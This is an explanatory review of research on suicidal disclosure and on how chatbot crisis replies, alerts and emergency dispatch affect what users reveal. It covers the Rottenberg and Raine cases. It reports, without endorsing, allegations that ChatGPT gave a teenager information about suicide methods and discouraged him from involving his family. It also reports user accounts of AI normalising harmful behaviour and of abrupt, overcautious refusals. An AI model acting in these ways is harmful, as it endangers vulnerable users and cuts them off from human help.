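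Family and friends often don't know either. In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) questioned 154 American adolescents who had wished to be dead at some point in their lives, and 28% had told no relative, friend or partner. Including the 30 adolescents left out because they had told everyone in their lives would lower the figure to 23%. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) reports a similar figure, 25%, among 100 adolescents in hospital, though some young people reach a psychiatric ward because they told somebody.

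It is unclear whether people who stay silent are in more or less danger than those who speak. In the Australian survey, 28% of those who had not told their professional had attempted suicide, compared with 59% of those who had told them. Mérelle and colleagues also found less frequent suicidal thoughts among adults who kept quiet. But the adolescents who had told nobody had more frequent thoughts than those who had told some people. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (Roske, Ragnini and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the month before their death. Some of those denials may have been true at the time. Still, a company can't assume that the users it deters from speaking are at low risk.

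### The reasons they give

McGillivray and colleagues report each reason as a share of all 513 participants, but the survey asked only the 191 who had not told their professional. This makes the reasons look rarer than they were, so the last column gives each reason as a share of those 191 people, who could choose several.

| Reason for not telling the professional | Number | Share of all 513 | Share of the 191 |
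|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that it would not stay confidential | 133 | 25.9% | 70% |
| Other problems interfered more with their life | 81 | 15.8% | 42% |
| Had never raised it, but expected judgement or a bad response | 74 | 14.4% | 39% |
| Doubted that a professional could do anything | 65 | 12.7% | 34% |
| The professional had never asked | 61 | 11.9% | 32% |
| An earlier response had upset them | 25 | 4.9% | 13% |

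Three times as many young people expected a bad response as had been put off by one in the past. This is partly because only people who have disclosed before can have had a bad response. But it also means a chatbot's crisis response could deter users from disclosing even if they have never seen it, if they have heard about it or assume it works like a hospital's.

Spears and colleagues asked about friends and family instead. Each adolescent considered the people they had not told about their suicidal thoughts and picked the one they confided in most. They then rated possible reasons for not telling that person from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Of the four groups of reasons, self-reliance had the highest average rating (2.64), followed by fear of negative reactions (2.41), resistance to intervention (1.49) and dismissal of suicidality (1.00). A gentler crisis response would do little for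 someone who wants to manage without help.

### When a rating triggers a phone call

Research that tracks people's moods by phone offers the closest human equivalent of a chatbot's escalation threshold. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) followed adults with recent suicidal thoughts who answered three short surveys a day for 30 days. Anyone who rated a suicidal thought at 2 or more out of 5 saw a reminder of crisis resources. If the rating for active thoughts reached 3, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours. Participants knew these rules from the start.

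81 participants later recalled having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 48 (59%) said they had denied the thoughts or rated them lower than they were, and 26 had done so more than once. Among the 49 who had considered denying the thoughts, 80% did not want the researchers to contact them, 55% feared a visit from emergency services and 33% feared involuntary hospitalization.

Many people feared a visit even though the researchers had explained in detail that survey answers alone could not lead to one. The researchers completed 78 check-ins during the study and never sent police or arranged a hospital admission. The possibility of a phone call, which was mild but likely, put off more people than these severe outcomes did.

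The 59% isn't directly comparable to the 16% of lost disclosures that would cancel the gain in the earlier example, because someone who hid a thought once in 30 days may have reported it on other days. The study also had no comparison group without phone calls, and some participants would have hidden their thoughts anyway out of guilt or embarrassment.

People may hide suicidal thoughts more often when the threshold for intervention is lower. In an earlier study that Knorr and Ammerman cite, Bentley and other colleagues (2024) intervened only when participants reported high suicidal intent, and 22% underreported their intent so that they would stay below the threshold. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, which had a lower threshold, 46% underreported their thoughts. The questions differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but Knorr and Ammerman think it played a part.

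The calls also had little measurable benefit. After a worse-than-usual rating, participants who had completed a check-in scored 0.27 points lower on the next survey, on a scale from 4 to 20, than those who had not. Knorr and Ammerman now recommend that researchers save personal contact for signs of imminent risk, such as a suicide plan. In terms of the threshold formula, they concluded that B was too small and C too large to justify a call at a rating of 3.

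### How people test a listener

In several studies from 2026, people with suicidal thoughts expect an overreaction, reveal the part that feels safe, and watch how the listener responds before they say more or withdraw. This sequence combines different people's recollections, since none of the studies followed anyone through all of it.

People can learn from strangers' stories to expect punishment for disclosure. Roske and colleagues analysed 98 popular TikTok videos found with searches such as "lying to my therapist". Of the 90 videos that gave a reason for concealment, 34% presented disclosure as leading to punishment, usually a hospital stay. Nine described being hospitalized after an honest answer. Because the searches targeted stories about lying, the videos can't show how common lying is. But they had been viewed 73 million times, and the researchers raise the possibility that such stories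 make viewers less willing to disclose.

Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *I just held it to myself*, interviewed 13 people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or after giving birth. One told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts but not that she was close to acting on them. Another played down thoughts of self-harm because she feared that her providers would "jump straight to the end of the line" before trying therapy or medication. Others, afraid of losing their child, said they were fine. A chatbot user who mentions only a wish to be dead may likewise be testing the response before mentioning a plan, which is another reason not to treat passive ideation as safe.

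How the listener reacts to a disclosure matters a great deal. In *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, by Fedorowicz, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), 41 people in the UK described talking to a general practitioner about suicide. When one of them disclosed at 17, a stand-in doctor called an ambulance and phoned her parents, who had known nothing about her mental health, and she felt humiliated. Another still refuses to say whether she is actively suicidal, because she fears the doctor will tell her parents or have her detained.

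A 28-year-old woman in the same study could talk openly with her long-term GP because "I know what she will say, and do". Much of the study's evidence about what makes honesty possible comes from this one patient, but her reason is plausible. A company could offer the same predictability by explaining its policy and keeping to it.

Doing too little also drives people away. One participant in Kobylski and colleagues' study told a doctor about her suicidal thoughts. The doctor asked whether she already had mental health care and, when she said yes, considered the matter closed. Participants were happiest with providers who did something concrete, such as prescribing medication or contacting a colleague. Dismissive relatives and friends also discouraged some participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study from asking for help again. If a developer raises the threshold for crisis mode to avoid frightening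 people, the assistant therefore still needs to respond with care to disclosures that fall below it.

### Police and ambulances without consent

Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) reports that most crisis hotlines will send emergency responders without a caller's consent if staff presume an "imminent risk" of suicide. Many hotlines intend this as a last resort.

The best figures on how often crisis lines send emergency services without the caller's consent come from 988, the US lifeline. CBS News reports from a white paper by Vibrant, which administers the service, that about 2% of nearly 2 million calls led to a visit from emergency services, with or without consent. Among callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, a quarter received a visit they had agreed to and another quarter received one they had not. If all the visits went to callers at imminent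 risk, half were involuntary, which is about 1% of calls, or nearly 20,000. At that rate, the 15.8 million calls that KFF counts since 988's launch would have led to about 160,000 involuntary visits. The true number could be quite different, because Vibrant's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) covers only centres that reported data and notes that counsellors vary in how they respond.

A visit from emergency responders can have lasting consequences. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, reports on a survey in which 20 of 43 respondents named police intervention as a risk of calling a hotline. They linked it to lost jobs, expulsion from school, violence and involuntary commitment. Trans Lifeline also warns of medical bills and the danger that responders will reveal a young person's gender identity to hostile parents. Callers may not be warned that a visit is coming. In 2020,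 the journalist Rob Wipond reported in Mad in America that lifeline centres covertly traced tens of thousands of calls while describing themselves as confidential.

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline run by trans people, refuses to make such calls. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* gives three exceptions: the caller asks for help, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child abuse law requires a report. The service says that before callers describe how they feel, they often ask whether it will contact anyone, and that many would not discuss even everyday matters unless it promised not to. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for all hotlines to end involuntary interventions.

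Its evidence on deterrence includes a 2015 survey of about 800 trans people. Around 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. About a quarter of all respondents said a crisis call had brought them into contact with police or emergency staff, even though only about 30% had ever called a hotline. That is hard to reconcile with 988's 2% figure, unless other people made many of the calls or people with bad experiences were more likely to take the survey. The survey is better evidence of how much trans people fear police visits than of how often those visits happen.

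The case for involuntary dispatch is strongest when a caller has already begun an attempt or can no longer respond, because they may be unable to ask for help and could die while responders wait for consent. Half of the 988 callers at imminent risk received no visit, which gives some support to the claim that dispatch is a last resort. Dispatch very probably saves lives in some cases, as its defenders say, but the 988 figures measure only visits, and nobody can observe what a caller would have done if no one had come. Nobody has counted the people who died after deciding not to call, either.

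People in crisis can sometimes get urgent help without involving the police. Most of the therapists interviewed for *I'm Going to Do Everything I Can*, a study of queer therapists, preferred not to rely on 911. One sends clients to a mobile crisis team or an emergency department instead. A crisis team that can reach the person as quickly as the police offers much of the same protection and gives the person less to fear.

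### Whether one response changes the next disclosure

Most of the direct evidence comes from people's own explanations. In the Australian survey, 25 of the 191 people who had stayed silent said they did so because an earlier response had upset them. Of the 299 who had told their professional, 52 (17%) said an earlier conversation about suicidal thoughts had helped. Those who had disclosed also reported a better relationship with their therapist, but disclosing may have improved the relationship rather than resulted from it.

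Trans Lifeline says in a fact sheet that trans youth are less willing to disclose suicidal feelings after involuntary hospitalization, citing a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues. The study's title refers to young people in general, so it may not support a claim about trans youth specifically. Involuntary hospitalization is also a far more drastic response than anything a chatbot does by itself.

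Two studies that tracked people over time had less clear results. Bentley and colleagues found that participants completed as many surveys after a researcher intervened as before, although they may have answered less honestly. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, 65% of the 17 participants who completed at least two check-ins had underreported their suicidal thoughts, compared with 47% of the 15 who completed one. These groups are tiny, and people with more frequent suicidal thoughts had more opportunities to underreport them.

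The only randomized evidence here is about encouraging disclosure beforehand. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* (Saini, Hunt and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial by Jerant and colleagues with 48 men aged 35 and over who had expressed thoughts of suicide. Men who used an interactive computer program tailored to them were more likely than a control group to discuss the thoughts with their doctor. The trial was small, but it suggests that software can help people tell another person about suicidal thoughts.

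None of these studies randomized the response to a disclosure and then measured what people disclosed next. Researchers could do this by phoning half of the participants after even a low rating and the other half only after they report intent, while showing everyone crisis resources, and then asking both groups anonymously what they had hidden. With about 60 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 46% versus 22%.

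### Which chatbot responses the evidence applies to

The human evidence is much stronger for some levels of response than for others.

| Level of response | Closest evidence from people | Likely effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about safety | 54% of young Australians said they would be more likely to tell a professional who asked | Increases it |
| Refer or show a banner | 1 of 43 people who suggested changes to Knorr and Ammerman's study wanted no 988 reminder; 7 found it encouraging to know about resources | Small, in either direction |
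| Human review | 70% of the silent young Australians worried about confidentiality | Reduces it if users know or suspect that staff may read their messages |
| Alert a chosen contact | 80% of those who considered denying their thoughts did not want a researcher to contact them | Reduces it, though perhaps less when the user picks the contact |
| Call emergency services | 55% of the same group feared a visit and 33% feared hospitalization | Reduces it even when a call is very unlikely |

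The wording of the question also matters. One of Kobylski and colleagues' participants would have said no to a question about "suicidal thoughts" but yes to one about wanting to end things or escape. An assistant that asks only about "suicidal thoughts" may get a sincere but misleading no.

A helpline number could still discourage people from disclosing suicidal thoughts for reasons that have little to do with hospitals. If it replaces the conversation, the user may feel brushed off, like the patient whose doctor lost interest after learning that she already had care. A user might also think the number means someone is monitoring the chat. These are guesses based on how people react to other people, and users' own accounts of chatbot replies are better evidence.

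Some of the young adults in Ghosh and colleagues' focus groups thought they might tell a non-judgemental chatbot more than they would tell a helpline worker, provided it kept them anonymous. If a company starts alerting other people, users may disclose less.

The evidence applies most directly to alerts for parents. Half of the young Australians were 17 or younger, and confidentiality was their most common concern. OpenAI's alerts may tell parents about distress that a teenager is hiding from them. A parent may also be the only person who can act in time, so this risk doesn't rule out alerts, but it justifies setting a high threshold and clearly telling teenagers in advance what a parent will and won't learn.

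## What chatbot users say about crisis replies

Most people who use chatbots for emotional support think a chatbot should suggest professional help to someone in distress. But many dislike stock replies, and the preference for crisis resources over more conversation is weakest among those at highest risk. These findings come from small surveys and interviews in which users recalled past replies or judged imaginary ones. The studies give some idea of how much an unneeded crisis response bothers people, but none measured whether users stopped disclosing distress afterwards, so the share *d* in the break-even formula remains unknown for chatbots.

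### What 202 users wanted

The most detailed study is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, by Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues. They collected 3.3 million Reddit posts from 33 communities, used software to find about 2,000 that mentioned both AI and severe distress, and drew a list of themes from 230 of those. They used the themes to design a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Nearly half of the respondents had wished they were dead or would not wake up, 37% had thought about killing themselves, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

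The most common reason users gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). About half as many (30.7%) said they could not afford professional help. A chatbot that tells users in the first group to call someone is therefore recommending what they were trying to avoid.

Even so, most participants approved of referrals. They reported which of 15 chatbot behaviours they had experienced and whether they thought chatbots should behave that way. The table shows six of these behaviours. Its last three columns cover only the people who had experienced the behaviour.

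| Chatbot behaviour | Had experienced it | Should do it | It depends | Should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting professional or crisis support | 89.1% | 80.3% | 18.0% | 1.7% |
| Suggesting a friend, relative or peer | 85.1% | 73.7% | 24.0% | 2.3% |
| Responding warmly | 97.5% | 81.5% | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| Promising confidentiality | 47.5% | 69.9% | 17.2% | 12.9% |
| Encouraging the user to keep talking to it | 77.2% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 13.7% |
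| Giving generic or repetitive replies | 81.2% | 8.1% | 27.5% | 64.4% |

According to the paper's text, 97.9% of those who had received a professional or crisis referral endorsed it. That figure is either a mistake or includes people who answered "it depends". By either figure, hardly anyone thought chatbots should not make referrals.

Generic replies were much less popular, and people who received them more often also reported worse outcomes. A stock helpline message is both a referral and a generic reply, so users may welcome the suggestion but resent the wording. But the survey had no separate question about helpline messages, and its "generic" category also included replies that mostly repeated what the user had said.

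Participants also rated the importance of seven chatbot qualities from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limits came first (4.46), transparency about privacy second (4.34), noticing a crisis fifth (4.16) and warmth last (3.99). The differences are small, and every quality averaged about "very important". Most of those who had been promised confidentiality thought chatbots should promise it, but a company whose staff may read flagged conversations cannot honestly do so.

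### Preferences at different levels of risk

The survey then asked participants to imagine that someone tells a chatbot they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Participants ranked six possible responses by appropriateness. "Acknowledge the user, then show standard crisis resources" came first overall. Participants were split on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

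Varadarajan and colleagues combined the rankings into a score from −3 to +3. A positive score means a participant ranked the three responses centred on resources or a human handoff above the three centred on conversation. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who had such thoughts, and +0.07 among people with two or more risk markers.

A score near zero means that a participant had no preference between the two kinds of response, not that they opposed crisis resources. The table shows how a hypothetical participant could rank a referral first and still have a negative score.

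| Response | Counted as | Example rank |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the user, then show crisis resources | Resources or handoff | 1 |
| Ask a few safety questions, then give tailored resources | Conversation | 2 |
| Ask what help the user wants and stay present while offering options | Conversation | 3 |
| Show crisis resources immediately | Resources or handoff | 4 |
| Keep talking, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear | Conversation | 5 |
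| Connect the user to a human immediately | Resources or handoff | 6 |

The conversational responses have an average rank of 3.33 and the others 3.67, so this person's score is −0.33. All six responses can lead to resources or human help but differ mainly in when and how. One of the "conversation" options is to ask before referring, which is often the better choice under the decision theory. A falling score may therefore mean that people at higher risk want questions first, that they dislike sudden handoffs, or both. The published averages do not distinguish between these explanations.

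The imagined disclosure is also much more explicit than a wish never to wake up, for which participants might have preferred a lighter response. And they were judging what would be appropriate for "someone", which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

### What people did after a referral

People may approve of a referral without following it. Varadarajan and colleagues compared the suggestions participants remembered with what they said they did during or after their conversations. They report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no association and 2 means the odds of the outcome are twice as high.

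| Chatbot's suggestion | Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional or crisis support | Contacted a professional | 1.09 (0.66–1.86) |
| Professional or crisis support | Contacted a trusted person | 0.91 (0.59–1.39) |
| Friend, relative or peer | Contacted a trusted person | 2.00 (1.34–3.49) |

This pattern doesn't show that chatbots should recommend friends instead of professionals, because it could appear even if the suggestions had no effect. Suppose 100 users have a close friend, and 60 of them will contact someone whatever the chatbot writes. Another 100 have no close friend, and only 20 of them will contact anyone. Users with a close friend tend to mention that friend, so the chatbot suggests making contact to 80 of them, but to only 40 of the others.

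Fifty-six of the 120 people who receive the suggestion contact someone, compared with 24 of the 80 who don't receive it. The odds ratio is 2.04, even though the suggestion changes nobody's behaviour.

Memory could create a similar association, because people who called a friend may be more likely to remember that the chatbot suggested it. The weak result for professional referrals is also hard to interpret, because its interval (0.66 to 1.86) includes both a useful effect and a harmful one. Chatbots may refer people to professionals more often when they are doing badly and find it hardest to act. Many participants also already had a therapist, and being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional (odds ratio 2.33).

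*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One person, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep.

But 60% did something else that the researchers considered helpful. They used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend or relative (18%). A company that counted only helpline calls would have missed these actions.

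The absence of helpline calls is less surprising given how broadly the researchers defined a crisis. Only four people described turning to AI with active suicidal thoughts, and many of the others were upset about a breakup, a family argument or a death. The researchers recruited people through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and 79% were satisfied with their AI conversation, so people who had given up on chatbots were probably underrepresented.

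Ajmani and colleagues conclude that chatbots should prepare people to seek help, for example by helping them decide whom to contact and what to say. They also interviewed 16 mental health clinicians and advocates, one of whom suggested asking whether the user has a person or place to turn to for support the next day. This could plausibly lead more users to follow a referral, but they did not test this.

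### Why the same reply can help or hurt

How a user takes a crisis reply depends partly on the conversation before it. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They studied refusals, defined broadly to include replies that change the subject. They divide the experience of a refusal into five phases: the user forms expectations, the chatbot judges a request to be risky, it words the refusal, it suggests other help, and the user decides what to do next.

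One user had come to see ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing about other people's conversations. When it refused to continue, he felt angry and sad, as if he were losing a friend. Another user, who was not talking about suicide, mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. This false alarm made him trust it less. It no longer seemed to be on his side, and he began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared.

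One woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones because she could tell at once that a safety rule had interrupted the conversation. She found gentle refusals harder to recognise and felt that they "pollute" the voice that is supposed to support her. Developers who try to hide a crisis response inside a friendly reply may therefore lose the trust of experienced users.

Users' reactions to referrals also depended on their circumstances. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The woman who preferred blunt refusals feared that calling 988 could bring police to her door, so a referral there was little help to her.

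The professionals mostly defended referrals. One argued that deferring to human care is safest because nobody knows how a user will interpret a chatbot's reply. Another warned that a bare crisis number could make a person feel that "the AI is hanging up on them", and suggested asking which of two services the user would be more likely to use, a question that adds one sentence to the reply.

In the survey, participants rated the effects of refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to neutral. Participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the immediate ones (3.49), which fits the man's change of mind. But most of the scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts about bad experiences, and only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal themselves. The averages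 are therefore weak evidence of how most users react.

The closest account of lost disclosures came from a professional describing her own practice. When she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, some clients feel betrayed and say they won't tell her anything in future. She can often repair the relationship over later sessions. A chatbot may not have later sessions, because a user can close the app or switch to a different chatbot, as one interviewed user did.

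### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that may occur when a chatbot's safety rules abruptly end an emotional conversation, especially without a transition. They suggest that the user may feel abandoned or ashamed and become less willing to seek help.

The idea is plausible, since the reactions that Tang and colleagues recorded match parts of it. But the central example in Ni and Yang's paper is a single anonymous social media post, supported by analogies with therapy and attachment theory. They present the paper as a concept and a research agenda, and make no definite causal claims. (Ni also founded an organisation that works on human–AI interaction in mental health.)

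They propose a "compassionate completion standard" instead. The chatbot would explain its limits before a crisis arises. When a safety rule applies, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the rule in plain words, offer two to four safe options and help plan the next step. It would also tell the user that the limit is not their fault, and leave a way to resume the conversation.

Much of this agrees with what users in the other studies asked for, but it risks delaying emergency help. Someone who is about to act needs that help in the first reply, not after several rounds of validation and explanation. Ni and Yang recognise this problem and call for trials to check whether the extra steps prolong dangerous conversations.

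*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) attributes cold referrals to developers' fear of liability and argues that a stock helpline message could discourage a teenager who is opening up for the first time. This is the same deterrence hypothesis, and the teenager is an example, not a measured result.

A company could test the hypothesis by randomly varying the wording of its referral and checking how often users mention distress over the following months. It would also have to survey them, because a drop in disclosures would not show its cause.

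### Complaints and testimonials

In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains of false alarms, in which hotline prompts appear even when the conversation is clearly autobiographical and not a request for help. The user says the prompts make them angrier and more distressed, and asks for softer responses and an option to turn the prompts off.

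Letting users turn off crisis prompts would respect those who know the prompts upset them. But users would make that choice on an ordinary day, as they do when they name trusted contacts, rather than in a crisis. A company could let users choose a quieter format, such as a small permanent link, and still give emergency information when someone describes a plan.

Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) includes testimonials both praising and criticizing chatbots. A woman who had lost her partner to suicide credits ChatGPT with saving her life, partly because she could say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. A man whose relatives had called the police on him complains that Gemini offered him only a hotline. Both had reason to value being able to talk without other people getting involved.

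Stacey Freedenthal, the clinical social worker who founded Speaking of Suicide, would rather people talk to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided it never encourages suicide. She also wants companies to employ professionals who can take over conversations with people who intend to attempt suicide soon. In an earlier post on the site (2025), she predicted that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it began notifying the police or other people. Her prediction is an expert's opinion, but it can now be tested because OpenAI has since introduced alerts.

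Testimonials cannot show how common either experience is. A user who calls the crisis line and feels better has little reason to post on a company's forum. People who died cannot describe what a chatbot did for them, and those who stopped using one rarely explain why. People who don't write in English are also missing from these examples.

### Who would turn to a chatbot

The people in these accounts chose to confide in chatbots, but many people with depression or anxiety would not. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would look for help with suicidal thoughts. They were less likely to choose a chatbot than to turn to friends and family or professionals.

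In a study of 58 people, those more inclined to use chatbots were less inclined to turn to friends but more inclined to turn to a partner, after adjusting for their general tendency to seek help. The sample is small, so these patterns could easily change in a larger study, but they suggest that the advice to "talk to a friend" will suit some chatbot users badly.

*AI or Human Support for Suicide Prevention?* surveyed 1,024 Japanese adults with severe psychological distress about using crisis chat services when suicidal.

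| Would use when suicidal | Share |
|---|---|
| Both human and AI chat | 15.6% |
| Human chat only | 5.7% |
| AI chat only | 3.9% |
| Neither | 74.8% |

Four in five people who would use an AI service would also use a human one, so they might well follow a good referral. The 3.9% who would use only AI have more to lose if a crisis reply drives them away. In the American survey, 16.3% of participants said AI was their only source of mental health support, and 70% of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

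These studies include few teenagers, although companies have designed some of their strongest interventions for teenagers. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of American adolescents and young adults, found that 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Their parents are therefore unlikely to know what the chatbot replies, let alone whether the replies make their children more or less willing to talk.

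### When people at highest risk want less escalation

People who have spent a night in an emergency department, or whose relatives have called the police, know more about escalation than developers do. The preferences of people at higher risk may reflect that experience. If they are also less likely to call a helpline, more bothered by a referral, or more likely to stop disclosing, each is a reason to set a higher threshold for them.

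The opposing argument is that their reluctance may be help negation, and so part of the danger. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* cites a study of 290 people in 27 countries. Those who went online for reasons related to suicide had a higher risk of suicide and were less likely to seek help offline than those who did not. On this view, a suicidal user's wish to keep talking to a chatbot may be a symptom, so the chatbot may be wrong to defer to it.

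Continuing the conversation also has risks. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people with recent suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits from AI as others, but more harm and more reliance on it. Of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 said an AI had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. These people may have received different replies or interpreted similar ones differently, so the survey does not show that AI made them worse. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* says young people who feel helped by a chatbot may delay seeking help from people while their symptoms worsen, although it cites no user research on this among minors.

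Help negation probably doesn't explain the whole difference in preferences. Participants were responding to an imagined disclosure, and many of those with suicidal thoughts in the past year were presumably not in crisis that day. A preference expressed in a calm moment deserves more weight than a refusal in the middle of an emergency. Letting users choose a trusted contact in advance allows them to decide while calm.

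Both arguments fit the decision theory, because a preference affects the threshold and the level of danger affects the probability. Suppose, as before and with invented numbers, that contact with a crisis service does 99 times as much good in an emergency as an unneeded referral does harm. Two users write that they wish they could go to sleep and never wake up.

| | User at lower risk | User at higher risk |
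|---|---|---|
| Chance of following a referral | 20% | 10% |
| Harm of an unneeded referral | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold for a referral | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| Probability of an emergency | 3% | 25% |

The higher-risk user is half as likely to follow the referral and minds it twice as much, so the threshold for referring them is more than three times as high. But their probability of an emergency is more than eight times as high, so they should still get the referral. The lower-risk user should not, even though they are more willing to accept one.

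The same reluctance matters more for an alert to a relative. With the values used earlier, the threshold for an alert is 40%. If the user minds an unneeded alert twice as much as those values assume, the threshold rises to 57%, far above this user's 25%. The assistant should offer a referral and keep asking questions, without alerting anyone.

This is a reason to change how an assistant refers people at high risk before changing whether it refers them. The assistant can acknowledge what they said, ask about their safety, offer a choice of services and stay in the conversation. Overriding someone's refusal is easier to justify when they describe an immediate plan and there is little time left to persuade them.

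One test of an override is whether the person later approves of it. The man in Tang and colleagues' study came to approve of ChatGPT's advice to seek help, advice that left the decision to him. The 17-year-old described earlier felt humiliated after their doctor called an ambulance.

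## Missed emergencies, company safeguards and the law

Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine are two of the best-documented cases of people who died after confiding in a chatbot. ChatGPT had recommended outside help to both of them, so a lower threshold for referral would probably have changed little. OpenAI has since added responses that involve other people. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 mostly require chatbots to refer users to a crisis service, which ChatGPT had already done.

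### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided for months in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Her family learned of the conversations months later, when the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of them on Rottenberg's laptop.

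ChatGPT recommended the 988 lifeline to Rottenberg but alerted nobody. It is unclear whether she contacted the lifeline. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* points out that a human therapist would have had to report the danger. Rottenberg had a human therapist but did not tell them that she was in danger.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that emerge over time, refuse harmful requests and direct people to trusted contacts and crisis services. She was describing ChatGPT in August 2026, whereas Rottenberg had used an older version. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Reiley may be right, but her daughter might also have told no one without ChatGPT.

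### Adam Raine

Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. It also states that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but chose not to use those measures for suicide and self-harm.

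OpenAI responded in court in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Claims Journal's article of the same title (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help.

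The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also blamed misuse, citing terms that prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's court filing "disturbing".

These are allegations and defences, not court findings. But it could both be true that ChatGPT referred Raine to help more than 100 times and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages.

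### What might have made a difference

| Change | Rottenberg | Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for a referral | Little, since ChatGPT had recommended 988 | Little, if OpenAI's count of referrals is right |
| Higher level of response | Possibly, since nobody close to her knew | Possibly, since the flags allegedly led to no intervention |
| Steadier behaviour over time | Unclear from the published accounts | Probably, if the allegations about harmful replies are true |

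The moderation scores show why the cut-off was not Raine's main problem. Even a strict cut-off of 90% would have triggered a response 23 times, if OpenAI had attached one to the flag. (The score measures confidence that a message contains self-harm content, not the probability that the writer is in danger. It should not be compared directly with the 40% threshold for an alert in the earlier example.)

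Alerting someone might have helped Raine, who said in one message the lawyers quote that he wanted someone to notice and try to stop him. Rottenberg's case is harder to judge, because she had hidden her thoughts from everyone who could have received an alert. If she had known that ChatGPT might contact her parents, she might have hidden them from ChatGPT too.

Raine's case also suggests that the system failed to use information from earlier conversations. The lawyers allege that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm, despite months of conversations about suicide. Software that scores each item separately can make this mistake however low its threshold is. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of its safety training may degrade in long conversations. A chatbot might correctly give a hotline number at the first mention of suicide but give a response that violates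 its safety rules many messages later.

The lawyers blame the failure on a change in OpenAI's instructions. They allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when self-harm methods come up.

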